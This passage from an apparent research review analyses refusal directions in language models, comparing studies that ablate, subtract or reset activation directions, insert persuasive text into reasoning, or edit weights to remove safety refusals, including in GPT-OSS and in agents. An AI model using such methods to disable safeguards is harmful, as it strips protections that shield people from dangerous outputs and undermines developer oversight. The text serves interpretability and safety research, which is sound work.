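| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9 | 93.1 | 96.3 |
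| Qwen 7B | 81.1 | 83.6 | 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.0 | 89.3 | 96.0 |

Many of the directions were moderately or strongly aligned with one another and with the difference in means. Piras and colleagues infer that refusal occupies a curved region, or manifold, that several similar directions cover together. On this view, requiring directions to be perpendicular, as Wollschläger and colleagues did, may discard useful ones.

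Ablating seven directions in Llama-2 7B reduced the distance between the harmful and harmless averages from 8.8 to 2.2, and the average distance of harmful prompts from their own centre from 5.9 to 1.3. The ablation therefore removed much of what distinguished harmful prompts from each other, possibly including their topics, so some of the directions may have had little to do with refusal.

Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, measures how often Qwen2.5 7B complies with harmful requests after ablation. Ablating the difference in means gave a compliance rate of 0.65, and ablating five directions found with Winninger's method gave 0.96. Two other five-direction methods, one of them the cone search, reached 0.72 and 0.74, so the number of directions alone doesn't explain the gain.

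Ablating random directions usually had no effect on refusal. In Qwen3 8B and 14B, ablating up to ten of them left the refusal rate unchanged. The exception was the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, where compliance rose from 0.22 to 0.45, so part of any apparent effect of ablation in a model that small may come from general disruption.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a stricter control, pushing activations along random directions instead of ablating those directions. Pushes shorter than the activation left refusal unchanged. When the push was longer than the activation, one of three random directions partly collapsed refusal, and the model gave wrong answers to 16 of 30 questions. A large enough push can therefore change refusal by its size alone.

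Winninger's later directions also failed the half of the usual test in which adding a direction should cause refusal. In Qwen3 8B, adding the first direction made the model refuse harmless requests. The second did so for some prompts but soon led to nonsense, the third and fourth had no clear effect, and the fifth had none. Ablating the later directions without the first was also much less effective. Winninger says it is unclear whether this comes from an implementation mistake or a misunderstanding of the geometry. Since the later directions help to remove refusal but don't reliably cause it, they may represent something that refusal depends on rather than refusal itself.

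### Where zero lies

Directional ablation sets an activation's projection on the refusal direction to 0. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that a projection of 0 doesn't necessarily mean "no refusal". An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, like the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, where 0 °C is 32 °F. If a model's refusal scale works this way, its neutral point could be at any value.

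Suppose harmless requests have an average projection of 2 and harmful ones an average of 7. Setting a harmful request's projection to 0 moves it past the harmless average, to a region where activations may rarely fall. Setting it to 2 moves it to the harmless average. The table shows what each operation does to an average harmless request, an average harmful one and a harmful one with an unusually high projection.

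| Operation | Harmless, at 2 | Harmful, at 7 | Harmful, at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the refusal vector | −3 | 2 | 4 |
| Ablate the direction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reset to the harmless average | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Add the refusal vector | 7 | 12 | 14 |
| Reset to the harmful average | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Subtraction gives the right answer for the average harmful request but moves the others to the wrong place. Ablation puts all three at the same point, but the wrong one. Resetting fixes both problems. In symbols, with $\nu$ for the harmless average,

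$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r} \cdot x) + \hat{r}\,(\hat{r} \cdot \nu) + \alpha r$$

where $\alpha = 0$ gives the harmless average along the refusal direction and $\alpha = 1$ gives the harmful one. The first two terms are ordinary ablation, and the third moves the reference point.

Setting the projection to zero can also fail to stop refusal. In the toy vectors used earlier, the harmless mean has a projection of −2.6 and the harmful mean 2.4, so ablation leaves every request about halfway between the two. Whether the model still refuses at that point depends on its refusal threshold.

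Marshall and colleagues tested this on ten open models, using Llama-3 70B to judge whether each reply was a refusal. The difference was clearest in RWKV v5, a recurrent model, which produced strings of random characters under ordinary ablation but wrote coherent text with the corrected reference point. They compare the two outputs side by side on only one prompt. Still, a reference point far from zero would explain why ablation damaged this model and not Llama-2, and it might also explain why removing a random direction affected RWKV-6 so strongly in Bosco and Srinivasan's test.

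In Llama-3 8B, adding the vector at a given strength made the model refuse some prompts and not others, whereas resetting brought the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts much closer together. The rates were closest at $\alpha$ = −0.5 and 1.5, although the theory predicts 0 and 1. Marshall and colleagues suggest that their vectors may be flawed or that ablation may not erase the information completely. A more sophisticated erasure method didn't help and often made the results worse. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers chose the layer for each model by looking at the steered replies.

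Under the affine account, the zero point for refusal is shifted. This could be true of a model with one refusal direction or a cone of directions, each with its own zero point. The account also affects how to read the evidence for several directions, because a single direction may do badly in a comparison only because the experimenter set the component along it to the wrong value.

### The case for one dimension

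*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the number of directions, $t$, beyond which adding more no longer improves control. The researchers tested one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama-3.1 8B. They counted a reply as a success only if the behaviour had changed and the text was still coherent, so steering that produced incoherent text could not raise the score.

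Safety refusal was measured as one-dimensional in both models. A single direction gave nearly the best score for inducing refusal, and ablating it alone suppressed refusals of harmful requests, even when the prompt told the model to decline them. In the Qwen model, ablating three or five directions made the replies less coherent and lowered the score.

The researchers found their directions by clustering the differences between harmful and harmless activations and by two methods that look for the main axes of those differences. All three methods worked in Qwen, and two worked in Llama. Principal component analysis, which failed in Llama, subtracts the average difference before it looks for axes. This removes the vector that the difference in means keeps, which may be why it did worse.

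The result is consistent with the cones, because a cone is a set of directions that each work alone, while steering dimensionality measures how many directions an experimenter has to use together. A model could have a five-dimensional cone and a steering dimensionality of one.

Five directions were not enough, however, to control refusals when the researchers told the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as a comparison of nuclear fission and fusion. Ablation was ineffective in Llama and damaged coherence in Qwen. The directions from safety refusals hardly helped either, which fits the failure of the single direction under Llama-2's system prompt. But the researchers calculated the directions for this test from activations at the end of complete replies. Such directions may describe text the model has already written rather than the decision to refuse, so their failure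 is weak evidence that general refusal is complex. The study also used only two models and 50 prompts per condition.

Some evidence suggests that different directions can have the same effect. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, pushing the model along any of the candidate directions led to a refusal rate of about one in three whenever the push made it open with a refusal word. This would be expected if the directions act only through the first word, although each result is based on 30 replies.

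### Why a higher score does not count dimensions

If ablating five directions removes more refusals than ablating one, refusal may have more than one dimension, or it may depend on exactly one direction and every estimate of it may be slightly wrong.

Suppose each estimated direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true one, and the errors are all perpendicular to each other and to the true direction. By the earlier formula, ablating one estimate leaves 36% of the signal in place. Ablating $k$ estimates together leaves

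$$1 - \frac{1}{1 + 0.5625/k}$$

which is 22% for two and 10% for five. The extra directions help because together they cover the true direction more fully. The estimates would also be fairly similar to one another, with a cosine of 0.64. Piras and colleagues found a similar pattern of aligned directions and took it as evidence for a manifold, but it fits a single direction mixed with the topic of each cluster about as well.

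Wollschläger and colleagues partially tested this explanation. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers of one model worked no better than ablating one. But those vectors all came from the same prompts, so they probably shared errors that combining them would not cancel.

Selection may also have inflated the gains from using several directions. For each number of directions, Piras and colleagues tried up to 512 combinations on validation prompts, and they then reported the best test result among the six numbers of directions. They did no comparable search for the difference in means. In Llama-3 8B, the gain from 15% to 82% with two directions is far too large for selection to explain, but in Qwen 7B the gain was only seven points, which selection could explain.

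The measured gain from extra directions depends most on the baseline, which is the single difference-in-means direction. With that direction, Piras and colleagues got 15.1% in Llama-3 8B and 38.9% in Gemma 2 9B. Wollschläger and colleagues got about 79% in both models, with other prompts and another judge. Part of the gap may come from the token position used to calculate the vector. Piras and colleagues always used the last token, but the best vector for Llama-3 8B in the original experiment came from the marker that ends the user's turn, four tokens earlier. If so, much of the gain that Piras and colleagues got from extra directions in Llama-3 8B made up for a poorly chosen first one.

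The same uncertainty affects more elaborate methods. When Piras and colleagues ran the single-vector optimisation of Wollschläger and colleagues on Llama-3 8B, it scored 32.1%, against 80.3% for the same model in the original paper. That gap of almost 50 points is larger than most of the differences researchers have used to argue for extra dimensions.

Llama-2 7B is the best candidate for a model that needs several directions. Piras and colleagues kept each model's default system prompt, and the difference in means then removed no refusals. With more directions, the rate of harmful answers rose from 7.5% with two to 25.8% with three, 45.9% with four and 59.1% with seven. Arditi and colleagues had also found that much of Llama-2's refusal survived under its system prompt, but they reported 22.6% harmful answers, which Piras and colleagues could not reproduce. A second route to refusal through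 the system prompt would explain both results. Repeating the search without the system prompt would test this by showing whether the extra directions still helped.

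## Reasoning models and the disputed case of GPT-OSS

An ordinary chat model starts its answer right after the last post-instruction token, so whether it will refuse has to be determined by that point. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary text that can run to thousands of tokens, and only then writes the reply. Whether it refuses could be determined at any point before the reply, so a direction measured at the last post-instruction token, the usual place, may be measured too early.

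Measuring the direction after reasoning begins is awkward because the difference in means needs a token that plays the same role in every prompt, and the twentieth token of one chain of thought doesn't correspond to the twentieth of another. Researchers have either averaged over the whole chain of thought or used the marker that closes it. *From Latents to Wires* (2026) used the closing marker when it applied the original selection rule to a GLM model with reasoning on. Three candidate vectors met the rule's conditions, the same number as with reasoning off, but the chosen one came from layer 29 instead of layer 19.

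A refusal can also reach the reply through the chain of thought. If the model has already written there that the request breaks a rule, it can still attend to those words when it writes its answer, even if an experimenter ablates the refusal direction from then on.

### Where the decision forms

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open reasoning models. Three were distilled, meaning they were trained to imitate a larger model: a Llama 8B and a Qwen 7B model trained on text from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3 8B, trained on the output of a larger Qwen3 model. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, learned to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Its training also included deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers.

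The team gave each model 2,446 requests, some clearly harmful and some borderline. For each request they generated five chains of thought, and for each chain of thought five replies. They scored the replies with StrongREJECT, a method in which a language model judges whether a reply refuses and how specific and convincing it is:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refusal}) \times \frac{\text{specificity} + \text{convincingness}}{2}$$

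Refusal is rated 0 or 1, and the other two ratings range from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0 overall, and a detailed harmful answer scores close to 1. The judge received the request and the reply but not the reasoning.

If a model decided before it began to reason, replies that share a chain of thought should vary as much as replies that don't. The table compares the average standard deviation of the scores in the two cases.

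| Model | Average score | Spread over all replies to a request | Spread over replies that share a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of the fall would occur even if the chain of thought had no effect. Suppose a model refuses 24 times out of 25 and complies once, at random. The standard deviation over all 25 scores is 0.196. Within the five groups, it is 0.4 for the group with the compliant reply and 0 for the others, an average of 0.08, which is about 60% lower. The averages for the first three models fell by less than that, so they are weak evidence that the chain of thought matters. GPT-OSS's fell by 93%, which this effect can't explain.

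Individual requests give better evidence that the reasoning affects refusal. For one request about identity theft, the DeepSeek Llama model refused in all ten replies generated from each of three chains of thought and complied in all ten from each of two others. This would almost never happen if the replies were independent of the reasoning. The team found at least 32 requests with a similar pattern in each of the two models they examined further, DeepSeek Llama and GPT-OSS.

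One experiment tested where in the chain of thought the decision to refuse or comply forms by cutting the chain off after each successive sentence and having the model finish it ten times from each point. The outcomes often stopped varying after the first sentence or two in DeepSeek Llama, but settled gradually over the whole chain of thought in GPT-OSS.

Small differences in wording could decide the outcome in DeepSeek Llama. Two opening sentences that restated the identity-theft request in similar words led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 attempts each. Openings that attributed the request to another person usually led to refusal. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in DeepSeek Qwen, which may have learned the association from the same teacher. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled models imitate the form of deliberation without much of its function. However,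 GPT-OSS is also larger than the distilled models, so the type of training may not be the cause of the difference. The team also chose requests whose outcomes depended on the reasoning, so the results don't describe requests that a model always refuses.

Reblitz-Richardson found that reasoning can change whether GPT-OSS 20B refuses a request, in either direction. When text inserted at the start of the reasoning argued that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused all seven requests that it had not reliably refused before. When the text argued that a prohibited request was acceptable, the model complied with six of ten requests that it had otherwise refused, and with five of ten in a repeat.

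The model's projection on the refusal direction also moved towards compliance as the second kind of argument got stronger. But its projections on about one in five random directions moved as far, so the movement isn't evidence that the argument worked through the refusal direction.

### Keeping, removing and rewriting the reasoning

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the role of the activations from the role of the text. They used the DeepSeek Llama model and 100 JailbreakBench requests, all of which it refused. They subtracted the usual difference in means from the activations under different conditions. The table shows the share of requests that the model then answered, at the layer that worked best.

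| Chain of thought | Vector subtracted during the reply | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original, kept fixed | None | 0% |
| Original, kept fixed | From the end of the prompt | 39% |
| Original, kept fixed | From the end of the reasoning | 43% |
| Removed | From the end of the prompt | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | From the end of the prompt | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering, then kept fixed | None | 48% |

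The same vector reversed 39% of refusals when it could affect only the final reply, and 94% when it could also affect the reasoning. Where researchers measure a direction is therefore a separate choice from where they apply it. A vector measured before the reasoning can still work if it affects the reasoning.

Steering the reply while keeping the original reasoning reversed 39% of refusals, and rewriting the reasoning alone reversed 48%. If the two effects were independent, combining them would reverse about 68%. Combining them reversed 94%, which suggests that they reinforce each other or that many requests need both.

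Yang and colleagues take the 70% as evidence that the original reasoning was rebuilding the refusal. They don't report how often the model refused with its reasoning removed and no steering, so the comparison lacks a control. A model trained to always reason first may refuse less when it can't, so some of the 70% may not be due to the vector. The study also covers only one distilled model, of the kind that seemed to decide in its first sentence whether to refuse.

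They also tested automatic methods of recognising refusals on 50 replies they had labelled by hand. A list of stock phrases identified only 36% of the refusals, but never labelled an answer as a refusal. A version of Llama Guard identified 84% of the refusals and correctly labelled 88% of the answers. The refusal score from the original experiment would therefore miss most of this model's refusals even before any intervention. It may suit GPT-OSS better, since the published examples of that model's refusals are a single stock sentence.

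### Ablation in four reasoning models

Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested whether directional ablation works as it does in ordinary chat models. They took 1,946 harmful and borderline requests and compared those that a model consistently refused with those that it consistently answered, whereas the original experiment compared harmful requests with harmless ones. The new comparison separates refusal from harm better, although the requests that a model answers are probably milder on average.

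The researchers built one direction by averaging over all the template tokens between the request and the reasoning. They built another by averaging over every token in the reasoning, using pairs of a request and a chain of thought, where each pair always led to a refusal or always to an answer. The two directions generally had low cosine similarity. The researchers then ablated each one at every layer and token.

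The table gives the share of 487 held-out requests that each model refused and its average StrongREJECT score after ablation on 24 requests that all four models had refused.

| Model | Refused before | Refused after, reasoning direction | Refused after, end-of-prompt direction | Score on 24 requests, reasoning direction | Score on 24 requests, end-of-prompt direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 38.7% | 0.4% | 10.1% | 0.89 | 0.29 |
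| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 29.8% | 3.9% | 4.1% | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.0% | 7.5% | 8.5% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 93.4% | 3.5% | 7.0% | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Refusal fell steeply in every model with both directions, but several models had middling scores on the 24 requests. One reason is that the larger set of 487 requests is easier. About a quarter of the collection comes from OR-Bench-Hard, whose prompts only sound dangerous, so some of the refusals that disappeared were over-refusals. The 24 requests, which all four models refused, are more likely to be plainly harmful. Results on the 487 also look better because a request counts as refused only if its average score is below 0.4, so replies of mixed quality can count as compliance.

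The DeepSeek Llama result is weaker than the 94% compliance rate that Yang and colleagues reported for the same model with a vector from the end of the prompt. They subtracted their vector instead of ablating it, built it from harmful and harmless requests, and counted a reply as compliance if a safety classifier flagged it as unsafe. StrongREJECT is stricter, since a vague reply can be unsafe and still score low.

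Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that a single direction separates refusal from general ability less cleanly in reasoning models than in chat models. After ablation, the models usually did worse on three hard benchmarks, covering competition mathematics, graduate-level science and general reasoning. They typically lost 5% to 30% of their original score. Two of the twelve results were exceptions. In the original experiment, most differences on standard tests were within the confidence intervals.

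The two results are not directly comparable. The original rule rejected any vector whose removal changed the model's output on harmless prompts by more than a set amount, while this study chose layers by how well ablation produced harmful answers while keeping the text coherent. This study's benchmarks were also harder and depend on long reasoning, which gives a small disturbance more chances to cause an error.

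The team measured this loss only for the reasoning direction, which comes from comparing text that argues for refusing with text that plans an answer. That direction may contain much about how the model reasons. The loss might have been smaller or larger for the end-of-prompt direction, which is closer to the original one. The result is good evidence that the reasoning direction is entangled with other abilities, but weaker evidence that every refusal direction in a reasoning model is.

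### Coherence as a condition of success

An intervention is more likely to stop refusal only by breaking the output in reasoning models, because it acts on far more tokens before the answer appears. If it had a 0.05% chance at each token of sending the text into a loop or gibberish, about 77% of 512-token replies would avoid this, compared with only 22% of 3,000-token outputs.

GPT-OSS 20B was the only model in the four-model study that often failed to finish its outputs after ablation. Without ablation, 2.4% of its outputs on the 24 requests were unfinished. Ablating the reasoning direction raised this to 4.1%, and ablating the end-of-prompt direction raised it to 39.9%. In the other three models, ablating the end-of-prompt direction left at most 1.4% of outputs unfinished.

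How a study counts unfinished outputs can change which direction looks better. Yamaguchi and colleagues scored them 0, and the two directions came out about equal in GPT-OSS, at 0.52 for the reasoning direction and 0.56 for the end-of-prompt direction. Without the unfinished outputs, the averages would be about 0.54 and 0.94. The end-of-prompt direction either broke the output or removed the refusal almost completely, while the reasoning direction rarely broke the output but often had a weaker effect.

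With a coherence filter, a refusal counts as reversed only if the new reply also makes sense. This is the right test of whether a direction controls refusal, since a model that can't write sentences hasn't stopped refusing in any useful sense. But the result then depends on how the researcher defines "makes sense", and a strict definition could reject a readable answer that repeats a few phrases.

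### Opposite results on GPT-OSS

Reblitz-Richardson used such a filter to test three directions in GPT-OSS 20B on held-out requests that the model had refused, drawn from many categories. Ablating the direction from the end of the prompt coherently reversed 4% of the refusals, and ablating the one from the last token of the reasoning reversed none. Ablating the direction averaged over the reasoning removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent, so the filter excluded those cases. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that ablating a single direction does not remove refusal in this model, and that refusal is spread across the chain of thought.

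By contrast, *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (2026) reports that intervening on the refusal direction lowered refusal rates on harmful multi-step tasks from 29–85% to 0–3% in four open-weight model families, including GPT-OSS 120B, and largely preserved general knowledge.

The four-model study had already found large effects in the 20-billion-parameter model, as had Marbut and colleagues in their work on mixture-of-experts models. The sharpest conflict is therefore between two studies of the same model.

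| | Reblitz-Richardson | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts behind the direction | Refused harmful requests, answered harmless ones | Refused and answered requests, all from harmful or borderline collections |
| Token position | End of the prompt, last reasoning token, or average over the reasoning | Average over the template tokens, or average over the reasoning |
| Test requests | Held-out refused requests from many categories | 487 held-out requests, of which the model refused 93.4% |
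| What counts as success | A coherent reply that no longer refuses | An average StrongREJECT score of at least 0.4, with unfinished outputs scored 0 |
| Result, end of the prompt | 4% of refusals reversed | Refusal fell from 93.4% to 7.0% |
| Result, average over the reasoning | 88% removed, but only through incoherence | Refusal fell from 93.4% to 3.5% |

Three failures don't establish that no single direction works. Each direction came from one way of choosing prompts, token and layer, and earlier cases showed that those choices matter a lot. In Llama-3 8B, for example, the measured effect of the difference in means ranged from 15% to about 79% across studies.

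### What could explain the difference

The coherence filter probably explains some of the gap between the two studies for the end-of-prompt direction, which left 40% of outputs unfinished in the four-model study. It can't explain all of it, because the outputs that did finish scored about 0.94, and only specific and convincing replies score that high. If the two studies had produced similar replies, the filter should have let through more than half of them instead of 4%.

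For the direction averaged over the reasoning, the filter matters more. Nearly all the outputs in the four-model study finished, but a finished reply isn't always coherent. They scored 0.54 on average, so some may have been poor enough to fail a strict check. The judge was also another copy of GPT-OSS 20B, instructed to give the higher score when in doubt. The team compared it with GPT-4o mini on 200 replies and found a small difference.

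The choice of layer may matter more than the filter. Yamaguchi and colleagues tried many layers and kept the one that raised harmful compliance most while leaving the output mostly complete and coherent. They therefore required coherence when choosing the vector, whereas a filter applied afterwards can only reject the damaged outputs that a poorly chosen vector produces. They chose the layer using some of the held-out requests, which would make their results look a little better but can't account for a drop of more than 80 points.

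The ablation method is another possible cause. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that removing the direction from the activations at layer 16 left refusal in place, while editing the attention and MLP output weights at layer 19 so that they couldn't write along it removed refusal completely. The appendix on GPT-OSS doesn't specify which method was used. If the experiment changed the activations at only one layer, a result of 4% would be unsurprising and would be weak evidence about whether refusal in GPT-OSS depends on one direction.

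Token position seems a less likely explanation, since both studies tested a direction from the end of the prompt and another averaged over the reasoning. For the end-of-prompt direction, one study used a single token and the other averaged over several. The four-model study did not test a direction from the last reasoning token. That direction's failure is plausible if the model has already written out its decision by then, because the words remain in the text.

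The prompts used to find the directions could matter too. Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal and harm directions in GPT-OSS were almost identical when taken at the end of the request (a cosine similarity of 0.977), largely because they came from overlapping prompts. Within the reasoning, the similarity was 0.49. A vector dominated by harm may have little effect on a model that can recognise harm and still reason its way to answering. A direction found by contrasting refused and answered requests of a similar kind should contain less of the harm signal.

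Model size is the clearest difference from the study of agents, but it should have had the opposite effect. Refusal seemed more spread out in larger models, so a single direction should be less effective in GPT-OSS 120B than in the 20-billion-parameter version. The study of agents also used multi-step tasks instead of single questions, and a model may refuse them for different reasons. In a task where the model calls software tools, it may never write the explicit refusal it would give to a question about a crime. Refusal rates in that study also started as low as 29%, which left less refusal to remove than in the other two studies, where refusal was nearly total.

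### A test that would decide it

The scoring explanation is the easiest to check. Applying the coherence filter to the four-model study's replies, and StrongREJECT to the other study's replies, would show how many of the reversed refusals count as successes under both rules. If almost none of the four-model study's reversals passed the filter, the two studies' results would be consistent, and only their definitions of success would differ.

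If many did survive, the next step would be to test both sets of directions on the same version of GPT-OSS 20B, using the same plainly harmful requests and the same kind of ablation, with layers chosen on separate prompts. Each output should be classed as refused, answered coherently, or broken, so that gibberish isn't mistaken for compliance. Ablating random directions that went through the same selection would show how much of the effect comes from disruption alone. Coherent text doesn't prove that the model can still reason, so it should also be tested on hard reasoning problems.

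The claim that refusal in GPT-OSS has no single direction would stand if every direction tested reversed only a few percent of refusals coherently. If one direction reversed most refusals and left problem-solving intact, the earlier failure would have come from the choice of vector or the way it was removed. The four-model study's results suggest that a direction could also remove most refusals but reduce some general ability. Repeating the test on the 120-billion-parameter model, with both single questions and multi-step tasks, would separate the effect of model size from that of the task.
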